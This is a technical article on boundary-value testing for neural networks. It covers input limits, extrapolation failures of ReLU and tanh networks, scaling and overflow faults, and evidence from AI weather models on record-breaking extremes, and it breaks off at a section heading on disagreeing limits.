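# Boundary-value testing of neural network inputs

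## Boundary-value testing and trained networks

Boundary-value testing checks a system on the lowest and highest inputs it is designed to handle, and on values just inside and just outside those limits. For a neural network, a tester runs the trained network on these inputs and records any output that is out of range or otherwise abnormal. For example, a network that estimates a car's braking distance from its speed might be designed for speeds of 0 to 130 km/h. A tester would try −1, 0, 1, 129, 130 and 131 km/h, and record any negative distance or sudden jump.

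Boundary-value testing comes from ordinary software testing, where textbooks have taught it for decades as boundary-value analysis. Software testers justify it by the kind of mistake that programmers make. Nobody programs a trained network line by line, so this justification needs to be re-examined before the method is applied to networks.

### The technique on ordinary software

Boundary-value analysis builds on equivalence partitioning, in which a tester divides the possible inputs into partitions, groups whose members the program should all process in the same way. If one member of a partition exposes a fault, any other member should too, so one test per partition is enough. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB)'s *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2024) teaches this method and then adds boundary values, which are the minimum and maximum of a partition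 whose members are ordered, as numbers are. In boundary-value analysis, the tester deliberately includes these values.

A form field that accepts ages from 18 to 65 has three partitions: too young (0 to 17), accepted (18 to 65) and too old (66 and up). The answer changes between 17 and 18 and between 65 and 66, so those four ages are boundary values. (Age 0 is also a boundary value, but no partition lies below it.) In the two-value version of the technique, the tester tries each boundary value and its nearest neighbour in the adjacent partition, which here gives the same four ages. The three-value version tries each boundary value and its neighbours on both sides, which adds 16, 19, 64 and 67.

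Boundary-value testing focuses on the edges because, according to ISTQB, developers are more likely to make errors there, by putting a boundary slightly too high or too low or leaving it out. The university course notes *Boundary-Value Analysis* call this a "boundary shift" and give the typical case of a program that should do something when a list has more than 10 elements, but the programmer types >= instead of >. Lists of 5 and 15 elements still give the right result, and only a list of exactly 10 exposes the fault.

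Hamburg and Roman, in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, went through the possible slips one by one for a login name of at least six characters. There are two correct ways to write the "too short" condition and ten ways to get the comparison operator wrong. The two-value tests catch eight of the ten. Carried over to the age field, one of the faults they catch and the two they miss look like this:

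| Condition in the code for "too young" | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| age < 18 (correct) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| age ≤ 18 | yes | yes | yes (wrong) | no | no |
| age = 17 | no (wrong) | yes | no | no | no |
| age ≠ 18 | yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |

The extra ages in the three-value version, 16 and 19, catch the last two mistakes. But those mistakes are crude, and one ordinary age from each partition, such as 10 and 40, would catch them too. Only the off-by-one error in the second row needs a test exactly at the boundary, because it rejects 18-year-olds and nobody else.

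*Using Distributed Representation of Code for Bug Detection* (2019) describes off-by-one errors as generally considered among the most common bugs in software. It notes that the right operator usually depends heavily on context, which makes these errors hard to spot and slow to find by reading the code. In *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes* (2021), Sellik, van Paridon and colleagues trained deep-learning models on about 1.6 million examples of faulty conditions. The models performed modestly on 41 real bugs from GitHub. When the team ran one on a large code base at the company Adyen, it flagged 36 methods, but the developers confirmed none of them as faulty.

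Evidence that boundary tests find more faults than other tests is mixed. According to *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020), early results cast doubt on whether partitioning and boundary-value analysis beat random testing, while later ones showed that boundary tests could detect more faults than either random tests or plain partitioning. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) finds no clear picture in the empirical studies and describes a more basic problem, which is that testers have no clear and objective method for identifying the partitions or the boundaries between them. This problem matters a good deal for a network but hardly at all for an age field, where the specification gives both boundary values.

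### What changes when the weights come from data

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. Mathematically it is a function from inputs to outputs. It consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z): it leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. A small network with one layer of such units computes

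f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and the maximum acts on each entry separately. Since every step is either a weighted sum or a ReLU, the output is piecewise linear in the input. It runs in straight stretches that meet at kinks, and a kink can occur only where some unit switches between zero and a positive value.

A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The ISO/IEC technical report *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (TR 29119-11, 2020) defines a parameter as a part of the model learnt from the training data, and notes that developers typically do not set it. Developers often freeze the weights after training, and ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) calls such a system "locked". The same input then gives largely the same output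 each time, with small differences from floating-point precision and parallel hardware, so an edge test is repeatable.

Suppose one unit in such a network computes max(0, 0.5 × age − 9). Its value is zero up to age 18 and rises from there. A little more training changes the 0.5 to 0.49, and the kink moves to about 18.4. Nobody typed an 18 into the first version and nobody mistyped it in the second. (There is a comparison inside max(0, z), and a programmer did write that one. But it compares with zero, it is the same in every ReLU network, and a bug in it could spoil outputs anywhere in the range, with no special tie to ages 18 and 65.)

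The classic reason for testing boundaries therefore does not carry over to trained networks, because the weights contain no written comparison for a programmer to get wrong. The usual justification for partitioning does not carry over either. According to the course notes, members of one class should follow the same path through the code, and mistakes gather where "if" statements and loops split the paths. In a plain ReLU network, every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, and the only forks are the ReLUs. A tester could partition the input space by which units are active, but no specification mentions those parts, and there can be an astronomical number of them.

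In the age field, the answer is supposed to change between 17 and 18, and the tester checks that it changes in the right place. By contrast, there is no reason for a network designed for ages up to 65 to behave differently at 66, and its outputs for the two ages will often be close. Hamburg and Roman discuss a similar problem in ordinary software, which they call "seamless transitions". For example, a bank might charge 1% of a trade, with a minimum of €1. The rule switches at €100, but the fee at €100.00 and at €100.01 is €1.00 under either rule, so tests at the boundary cannot show whether the programmer put the switch in the right place. They recommend testing amounts where the two rules give different fees, such as €100.50. A network usually has no second rule beyond the limit. A test at the edge can still show whether the output there is acceptable, but not whether the limit is in the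 right place. The reason to test there must therefore be how networks behave where training examples are sparse or input values are large.

The original reason for boundary-value testing, that programmers make mistakes at limits, still applies to the code around the network. Suppose a network takes temperatures from −40 to 60 °C. Ordinary code rejects readings outside that range (validation), converts the rest to numbers between 0 and 1 by computing (t + 40)/100 (scaling), and may force stray values to the nearest limit (clipping). A programmer can type t < 60 instead of t ≤ 60 and reject a legitimate reading, or put the clipping before the validation, so that a reading of 75 becomes 60 and the range check never rejects anything. Tests at 60 and 61 catch both mistakes. If the training program divides by 90 but the operational system divides by 100, the mismatch distorts nearly every input.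 ISTQB recommends comparing the training and operational pipelines directly, which would reveal this fault. It also prescribes conventional component tests for the non-AI parts of a system, including the data pipeline, followed by integration tests to check that the model receives its inputs as expected.

Herbold and Haar (2020) show in *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* that extreme inputs can expose bugs in hand-written code. They fed valid but awkward data to 53 classification and 19 clustering algorithms from three established libraries (Weka, scikit-learn and Spark MLlib) and looked for crashes. They found eleven previously unknown bugs, two of them critical because they caused uncontrolled memory use that could crash other programs on the same machine. Most of the bugs appeared with extremely large values, close to the maximum that the computer's number formats can hold. This is good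 evidence for testing code with extreme values, but it is very little evidence about learned weights, because the faults were in the libraries' code and few real sensors will ever produce values like 10³⁰⁰.

Herbold and Haar also had trouble applying the textbook procedure to machine learning. Taken literally, it sets one input at a time to its boundary and keeps the others at unproblematic values. They objected that this ignores the many interactions between inputs, and that a learning algorithm may fail because of the shape of a whole data set, even when no single value is extreme. The second objection is about training, but the first also applies to a finished network.

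### Input limits, training data and decision boundaries

People in this field use "boundary" for at least three things, which differ in a neural network. For example, a bank's network might take an applicant's age and yearly income and return "approve" or "refuse". The bank chose to design it for ages 18 to 65. Those two ages are input limits, the lowest and highest values of one input for which the network should work.

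The edge of the training data is where the examples end. The bank's past applicants might range in age from 21 to 63, with few over 60 and nobody under 25 earning more than €80,000. Here the edge is irregular and lies inside the input limits. A 24-year-old applicant earning €150,000 is within the range of ages and, if some older applicants earned as much, the range of incomes, but is far from every example.

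The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier changes from one answer to another. For the bank, it is a line or curve across the plane of ages and incomes, and it may pass through ordinary applicants, such as a 40-year-old on €30,000. In *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu and Bayley (2021) observe that the boundaries between classes are often unknown when a program comes from machine learning. They represent a boundary by pairs of nearby inputs that get different answers, and testers have to search for these pairs.

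In the age field, the program's answer changes at 18 because 18 is the input limit, so the limit is also the decision boundary. This is probably why the word "boundary" has been used for both. In their work on machine learning, Herbold and Haar had to state that their input boundaries are unrelated to the decision boundaries of models. Confusing the two leads to bad test reports. A classifier has to switch from "refuse" to "approve" somewhere, so a switch as income passes €30,000 is not in itself a fault, but a switch between ages 64 and 65 with everything else equal would need explaining.

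The input limits determine the types of test. An edge test puts one input at or next to a limit and leaves the others at nominal values, which are ordinary values well inside their ranges, such as age 65 and income €35,000. If the output is bad, the tester has a fair idea which input to look at. *DSpec2Test* (2026), a test generator for the programming language Dafny, works similarly. After a first test with every variable free, each boundary test fixes exactly one variable at a boundary value and leaves the rest free, which avoids conflicting constraints. For inputs that vary continuously, "next to" also needs a step size. According to the course notes, a test point some distance beyond a boundary can detect only shifts at least that large.

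A corner-case test sets two or more inputs to extreme or rare values at once, such as age 65 with an income of zero. Other published definitions of "edge case" and "corner case" differ from these. Hamburg and Roman say that the syllabus's technique does not readily apply where behaviour depends on a combination of inputs, so corner-case tests need a separate method.

An outlier is an input outside the stated range of at least one quantity, such as an applicant aged 70. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not it lies inside the stated ranges. Applicants from a country with quite different wages could all be out-of-distribution without any of them being an outlier. Conversely, if the bank had trained the network on customers up to age 75, an applicant aged 70 would be an outlier by the bank's rules but similar to the training data.

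A test oracle is the rule or reference a tester uses to decide whether an output is correct. It may be a specification, another program or a human expert. For the age field, the specification is enough, since 17 must fail and 18 must pass. But nobody has written down the right answer for a 65-year-old on €35,000. ISO/IEC's 2020 report uses the term "test oracle problem" for this difficulty. ISTQB suggests, among other things, agreeing on acceptable ranges for the output, such as a maximum stopping distance for an autonomous car. An edge test can then fail even if no one knows the exact correct value.

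### Two ISO/IEC documents on testing AI

TR 29119-11 is an introduction, mainly for testers new to AI. It treats the oracle problem as the main challenge and gives guidelines for black-box testing of AI systems, which makes no reference to their internals. The chapter on black-box testing has sections on combinatorial testing (chosen combinations of several input values), back-to-back testing (comparison with another version of the system), A/B testing, metamorphic testing (expected results worked out from earlier results) and exploratory testing. It has no section on boundary-value analysis. A separate chapter covers testing based on a neural network's internals, with measures such as neuron coverage, the share of units that a set of tests activates.

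ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (November 2025), gives requirements as well as guidance for applying the general software-testing standards, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, to AI systems. Under this document, testers start from a system's risks and choose test approaches to treat them. It includes boundary-value analysis as an example in its definition of "test design technique", which comes from the 29119 series.

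TS 42119-2 also separates unit testing from model testing. For AI systems, unit testing typically concentrates on code below the level of the model. Model testing examines the model as a whole and typically comes between unit testing and integration testing. Edge tests are useful in both. A unit test of a scaling routine can find a mistyped limit without running the network. Model testing covers cases where an input, such as an age of 65, reaches the network intact but produces a wild output.

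## Why a network can fail at the limits of its inputs

A trained network can fail at or near an input limit for five main reasons. The training data may contain few examples there. The input may lie beyond all the examples, forcing the network to extrapolate. Activation functions such as tanh may level off. The preprocessing code may scale or clip the value incorrectly. A large value may overflow the number format. More training data can fix a shortage of examples but not an overflow, so a tester who finds a bad output at a limit still has to find the cause.

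### Few training examples near the limits

Training reduces the average error over all examples. If only 20 of a bank's 10,000 past applicants were over 60, they make up 0.2% of the examples, so correcting the network's errors on them barely lowers the average unless those errors are very large. A similar case in language models is under-trained tokens, pieces of text that are in the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in the training data.

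Even when training examples are evenly spaced, they constrain the fitted curve less at the limits of the range than in the middle, because a limit has examples on only one side. When a straight line is fitted to many evenly spaced, noisy measurements, the variance of the fitted value (the average squared error that the noise causes) is four times as large at either end as in the middle. For a cubic curve, it is about seven times as large. No equivalent figure exists for neural networks, but they are more flexible than a cubic and have the same one-sided data at the limits.

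A network can give poor outputs near a limit even when its training data include more extreme cases. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts by GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the weather, for five rainstorms from 2020 to 2023 that each brought at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data included a storm of the same type with 126 mm, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

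Scarcity is probably only part of the explanation. Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, also blurs the peak of a storm. FuXi, another weather network, predicted a peak of around 25 mm for a 2024 storm in Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in both forecasts, so its rarity cannot explain the difference.

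### Extrapolation past the data

Beyond the last example, nothing in the training data holds the output in place. A car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so squaring is a realistic function to try. Take a network with two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 1)

At x = 0, 1 and 2, the network outputs 0, 1 and 4, which matches x². Between those points its output follows straight lines slightly above the curve, and its largest error on [0, 2] is 0.25, at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. Above 2 there are no more kinks, so the output keeps rising by 3 per unit while x² gets steeper, and the gap between them is (x − 1)(x − 2). At x = 10 the network outputs 28, but the true value is 100.

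Just outside the range, however, the error is still small. At x = 2.1 it is 0.11, less than the worst error inside the range, and it does not pass 0.25 until x reaches about 2.21. A tester who tried only one value just beyond the limit would wrongly conclude that this network extrapolates well.

A person can pick these weights by hand, so the example leaves open what training would produce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, answered that question for a simplified case. Any ReLU network has a finite number of straight pieces, so along any ray its output must become a straight line eventually. They proved that in a trained network this happens quickly. Start at the origin, move a distance t in some direction v, and then take a further step h in the same direction. As t grows,

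f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β · h

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the actual slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

The proof assumes one layer of ReLU units trained on squared error. It also assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", a theoretical idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale, and learns in infinitely small steps. But in experiments with real networks of various depths and widths, trained at various learning rates, straight lines still fitted the predictions outside the training data almost perfectly (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit), so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

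Xu and colleagues also found that extrapolation can work when the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Under the same idealised assumptions, the trained network then converges to the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the data lacked some directions, for instance because certain inputs were always negative or one input never varied.

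If the code scales every input to between 0 and 1, no training example has a negative coordinate, so the data cannot extend in every direction from the origin and the theorem does not apply. Scaling to between −1 and 1 can meet the condition about directions, provided that the examples surround the origin.

### High confidence far from the data

In a classifier, extrapolation can produce an answer with near-certain confidence and no basis in the data. A typical classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores f₁, …, f_K into confidences with the softmax function:

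confidence in class k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input indefinitely drives a ReLU network's confidence in some class toward 100%. Far enough out, the input stays within one region where the network is linear, so each score changes at a constant rate and the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. If two classes start with equal scores that move apart by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence in the leading class is 62% at distance 1 and 99.3% at distance 10.

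The theorem has three conditions. The scores must be piecewise linear, as they are in ReLU networks. Within any one piece, no two classes may have identical weights, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. Finally, the inputs must be unbounded. The theorem therefore does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, or networks whose inputs are limited by a working range check, although a network can still be overconfident within the permitted range.

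Both theorems cover rays from the origin, along which all inputs grow together, but an edge test changes only one input. The argument from straight pieces still applies, because it works along any straight line. If one input keeps growing and the class scores have different slopes in that input, the confidence again tends to 100%.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a constant. This only postpones the problem, because the gaps between the scores still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class equal confidence on them. This greatly reduced confidence far from the real data with little loss of accuracy, but did not guarantee low confidence there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to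 the network and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. In ReLU networks, the extra class receives the highest score when the input is far enough from the data. The 2018 theorem still applies to standard ReLU classifiers, but developers can avoid the problem by changing the architecture.

### Saturation of bounded activations

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It is steep around zero and nearly flat further out. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(3) is 0.995, and tanh(300) is effectively 1. A unit whose input falls on the flat part is saturated, meaning that a change in its input hardly changes its output.

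A single tanh unit can imitate squaring at the same three points as the ReLU network:

g(x) = 4 + 4.243 · tanh(0.8814 · (x − 2))

On [0, 2] its error stays below 0.08, so it fits the curve better than the ReLU network does. Outside that range it behaves quite differently:

| x | True value x² | ReLU network | tanh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
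| 2.1 | 4.41 | 4.3 | 4.37 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 8.24 |

The tanh network never gives more than 8.25, however large x becomes. Any network whose last step is a weighted sum of tanh units has such a limit, because its output cannot exceed the bias plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Failure of neural networks out of training bounds* (2020), a blog demonstration, describes a network of 50 sigmoid units (sigmoid is similar to tanh but runs from 0 to 1) that fits x² closely over its training range but goes wrong immediately outside it.

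Saturation is easy to miss because the output stays moderate. A tester would notice the −0.24 in the table, since no square is negative, but could miss the 8.24, which is a possible square. Saturation can also begin inside the input limits. Suppose the braking-distance network gives 85 metres at 120 km/h and still gives 85 metres at 130. Each number is plausible alone, so the tester finds the fault only by comparing them. Saturation is also hard to correct through training, because the slope of tanh at 5 is about 0.0002 and the adjustments to the weights are proportional to that slope.

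ReLU is not always safer than tanh. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well when the true function was itself a tanh and the training range was wide enough. A tanh network is better suited to a quantity that levels off, such as the output of a pump at full power, than to one that keeps rising without limit.

### Faults in scaling and clipping

Sometimes the network is sound but receives the wrong number. Mistyped limits and steps in the wrong order can cause this, but so can scaling code that works as the programmer intended. A common method, min–max scaling, subtracts the smallest value in the training data and divides by the range, so that the training data run from 0 to 1. The bank's past applicants were aged 21 to 63, so an age of 18 becomes −0.07 and an age of 65 becomes 1.05. Both ages are within the input limits, but the network has to extrapolate for them.

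If the code also clips the scaled values to the range 0 to 1, applicants aged 63, 64 and 65 all become 1. The network then cannot tell them apart, so its outputs at the limit look reassuringly steady. A single bad record can also distort min–max scaling. If someone typed an income of €100,000 as €10 million, everyone else's income would be squeezed into roughly the lowest hundredth of the scale.

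Other conversions break at one particular value. Developers often take the logarithm of incomes because a few are so large, but the lower limit for income is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Image code often stores brightness as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. In many programs, adding 10 to a brightness of 250 wraps the result round to 4, which turns a nearly white pixel nearly black.

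Edge tests are good at finding these faults, but only if the tester feeds raw values through the whole pipeline. A test that starts with an already scaled 1.0 skips the faulty code. Recording the scaled number next to the output also helps, because a tester who sees that an age of 65 became 1.05 can identify the cause immediately.

### Numerical overflow

Computers store each number inside a network in a fixed number of bits. Half precision uses 16 bits per number to save memory and time, and its largest finite value is 65,504. Squaring 300 in half precision gives infinity, because 90,000 exceeds that limit. If a later step subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is NaN ("not a number"), and any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN.

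Many networks contain normalisation layers, which use the variance of a group of values to rescale them to a standard spread. One way to compute the variance is to subtract the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. If the values are all around 300, both terms overflow to infinity in half precision, and subtracting one from the other gives NaN. Softmax can also overflow because it takes the exponential of each score, and e¹² is about 163,000, which is too large for half precision. Programmers avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from all the scores, which leaves the confidences unchanged.

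Boundary-value analysis is designed for sharp boundaries like the one at which overflow occurs. In half precision, 255² = 65,025 fits and 256² = 65,536 does not. But this boundary applies to a value inside the network and is not in the input specification, so a tester can only find out by experiment which inputs push an internal value past 255.

In half precision, everyday quantities can overflow, whereas most of the bugs Herbold and Haar found involved more extreme values. Normal air pressure at sea level, about 101,325 pascals, becomes infinity before the network computes anything. The bfloat16 format also uses 16 bits and reaches about 3 × 10³⁸, but it keeps fewer digits and stores 90,000 as 90,112. Edge tests have to run in the number format of the deployed system, because a network that passes every test in 32 bits on a developer's computer may still return NaN in half precision on the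 device.

### Evidence from AI weather models

Much of the recent evidence on how trained systems behave at the limits of their inputs comes from weather forecasting. An AI weather model takes in the state of the atmosphere (temperatures, winds, pressures) and typically predicts the state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input, repeating the process until the forecast covers several days. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The weather keeps breaking records, so researchers can test the models on values outside the training data.

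In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they deleted every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed almost all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained another version with a random quarter of the data deleted but the strong storms kept, and two more with strong storms deleted from only one ocean basin. They trained each version from five random starts, which gave 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023 in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa.

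The models that had strong storms in their training data forecast the strengthening fairly well. The model trained without those storms produced forecasts that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, the model weakened it. A few of its forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this failure, since the model did about as well as the others on global weather and on weaker cyclones.

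That version's training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics, where pressure and wind are related differently. A check of each input's global range would therefore have found nothing unusual. Models that lacked strong storms in only one basin did much better in that basin than models that lacked them everywhere. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained models on 3 of 13 storms. They evidently learned something from similar storms in another ocean that they did not learn from weaker storms in the same ocean.

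The Dubai storm of April 2024 brought about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to an area where the maximum in GraphCast's training data was 33 mm, yet GraphCast forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The model had apparently relied on heavy rain in other places. When Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never exceeded 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. Dubai's rain was beyond the local limit but well within the range of similar storms elsewhere, so the original forecast is weak evidence that GraphCast can predict rain beyond both limits.

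#### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested many more events. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a point on the map went beyond every value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Over the whole year, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES, the physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). On the records, however, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if something capped their forecasts near the old maximum.

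*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for this underestimate, attributing it to a pull towards the average. The strength of the pull depends on the training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises). If the network has enough capacity, its architecture makes no difference.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that these errors show a failure to extrapolate. A model that minimises squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature has a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and forecasts 38 °C. On days when the temperature beats a record of 40 °C, it averages about 41 °C, so the forecast is about 3 degrees too low. On days when it passes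 42 °C, the forecast is almost 5 degrees too low on average. The error grows with the margin above the record, although the forecaster has made no mistake. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the ranking for temperature in 2020 depends on the reference data. Against ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records, but against ECMWF's own analysis, HRES had smaller errors. For the strength of record winds, HRES had smaller errors against both.

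Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They repeated one comparison using only records that both GraphCast and HRES had forecast, and HRES was still more accurate. Even so, the fact that the error grows with the margin is poor evidence of a cap, because a model that predicted the average perfectly would show the same pattern.

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller when measurements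 from weather stations were used (50–52% for the two AI models, 62–63% for the physics ensemble). A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's 39–45% to 9–16%, but the AI models still scored better on measures that also penalise false alarms.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested a threshold two standard deviations beyond the old record. For heat two days ahead, the advantage of four AI ensembles over the physics ensemble grew from 18–34% at the record itself to 55–62% at the new threshold. Much of this advantage came from the physics ensemble's errors. It forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, and on those WeatherNext 2's whole forecast scored 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. The results for extreme cold are better evidence of extrapolation,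 because all four AI models also did better on the cold events that occurred.

A local record is a weaker test than the deleted cyclones because the model may have learnt from something similar elsewhere, as the Dubai storm showed. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

#### Cyclone winds and generated storms

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the positions of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than the physics ensemble did. However, the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. Part of this error comes from its training data, ERA5, which understates the strongest winds in cyclones. A network can therefore be wrong at the extremes even when it reproduces its training data accurately.

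Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, addressed that problem directly by training a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate on average than those of HAFS, a specialised physics-based hurricane model. This is strong evidence that better examples of extremes help, but the comparison does not show how the model would perform without them.

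A model that generates rainstorms comes closest to successful extrapolation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained a model called StormGen on the rest. StormGen was then given the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and a signal that the storm belonged to an extreme type. It produced many storms beyond the boundary of its training data, some of them close to the longest and most intense of the withheld ones. This shows that a network's outputs can go well past its training examples in a realistic direction. StormGen's task was easier than the one FourCastNet failed, though, because the signal indicated an extreme storm and the model had 32 attempts at each.

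## Setting input limits and choosing the test points

An age field has only the two limits given in its specification, but an input to a neural network can have several upper limits: the maximum in the specification, the highest value the sensor can read, the highest value in the training data and the largest number the format can hold. These limits are rarely the same, and a bad output means something different at each, so a tester needs to find them all before choosing test points.

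### Where the limits come from

The first place to look for input limits is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated operating conditions a network is designed for, including their ranges and dependencies. The idea came from self-driving cars, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since adopted it for aircraft. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) contains a first set of objectives, not final rules, but much of the recent work on input limits responds to it.

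A whole system can have a wider ODD than the network inside it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of aircraft takeoff software that has to handle altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft and speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound). Too few recorded takeoffs below sea level exist to train the network on, so the developers restrict it to 0 ft and above. Both lower limits need tests. At −1 ft, the tester checks that the software keeps the input away from the network and handles it another way. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so actual use can also go beyond the specification.

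*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to work out the ranges. Developers start from the conditions in which the whole system must operate, then refine them using industry standards, sensor specifications and existing data sets. They also record which sensor supplies each input. A sensor's own range is often wider than the ODD and may include special values, such as the −999 that a thermometer with a broken cable might report. O'Reilly's *Verification, Validation, and Testing of Engineered Systems* includes such error values among the boundary values to test.

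Some inputs do not come straight from a sensor. VerticalCAS is an open-source research system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. One of its inputs is τ (tau), the time until the two aircraft come too close horizontally. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) defines it as

τ = (r − 500 ft) / v

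where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and v is the speed at which they approach each other. At a distance of 10,500 ft and a closing speed of 200 ft/s, τ is 50 seconds. If the aircraft fly side by side, v is zero and the division fails. If they are moving apart, τ is negative. No sensor manual lists these limits, so the tester has to find them in the formula.

The minimum and maximum of a data set can be misleading because values may be sparse or missing between them. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined 1.97 million rows of data from simulated VerticalCAS encounters. The intruder's relative altitude covered 93% of the intended range of −2,800 to 2,800 ft, but most of the values lay within 500 ft of zero. The aircraft's own climb rate covered 88% of its range,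 but when the team divided that range into 100 parts, about a third were empty. A network trained on data like these would have few examples even well below the official maximum. A tester can allow for this by checking a histogram and adding test points at, for example, the 1st and 99th percentiles.

The recorded values of τ had the opposite problem, spanning almost four times the intended 40 seconds, which shows that inputs can fall outside the limits set in the ODD. Many values were negative, presumably because the recording continued after the aircraft had passed each other.

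The data type also sets a limit, such as 255 for an 8-bit brightness or 65,504 for a half-precision number. When an input has no other limit, testers can create an artificial one, such as the largest integer the program can store. *Boundary-Value Analysis* warns that this choice is arbitrary and can lead to messy tests. For a network, the largest value the sensor can report is usually more useful.

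### When the limits disagree

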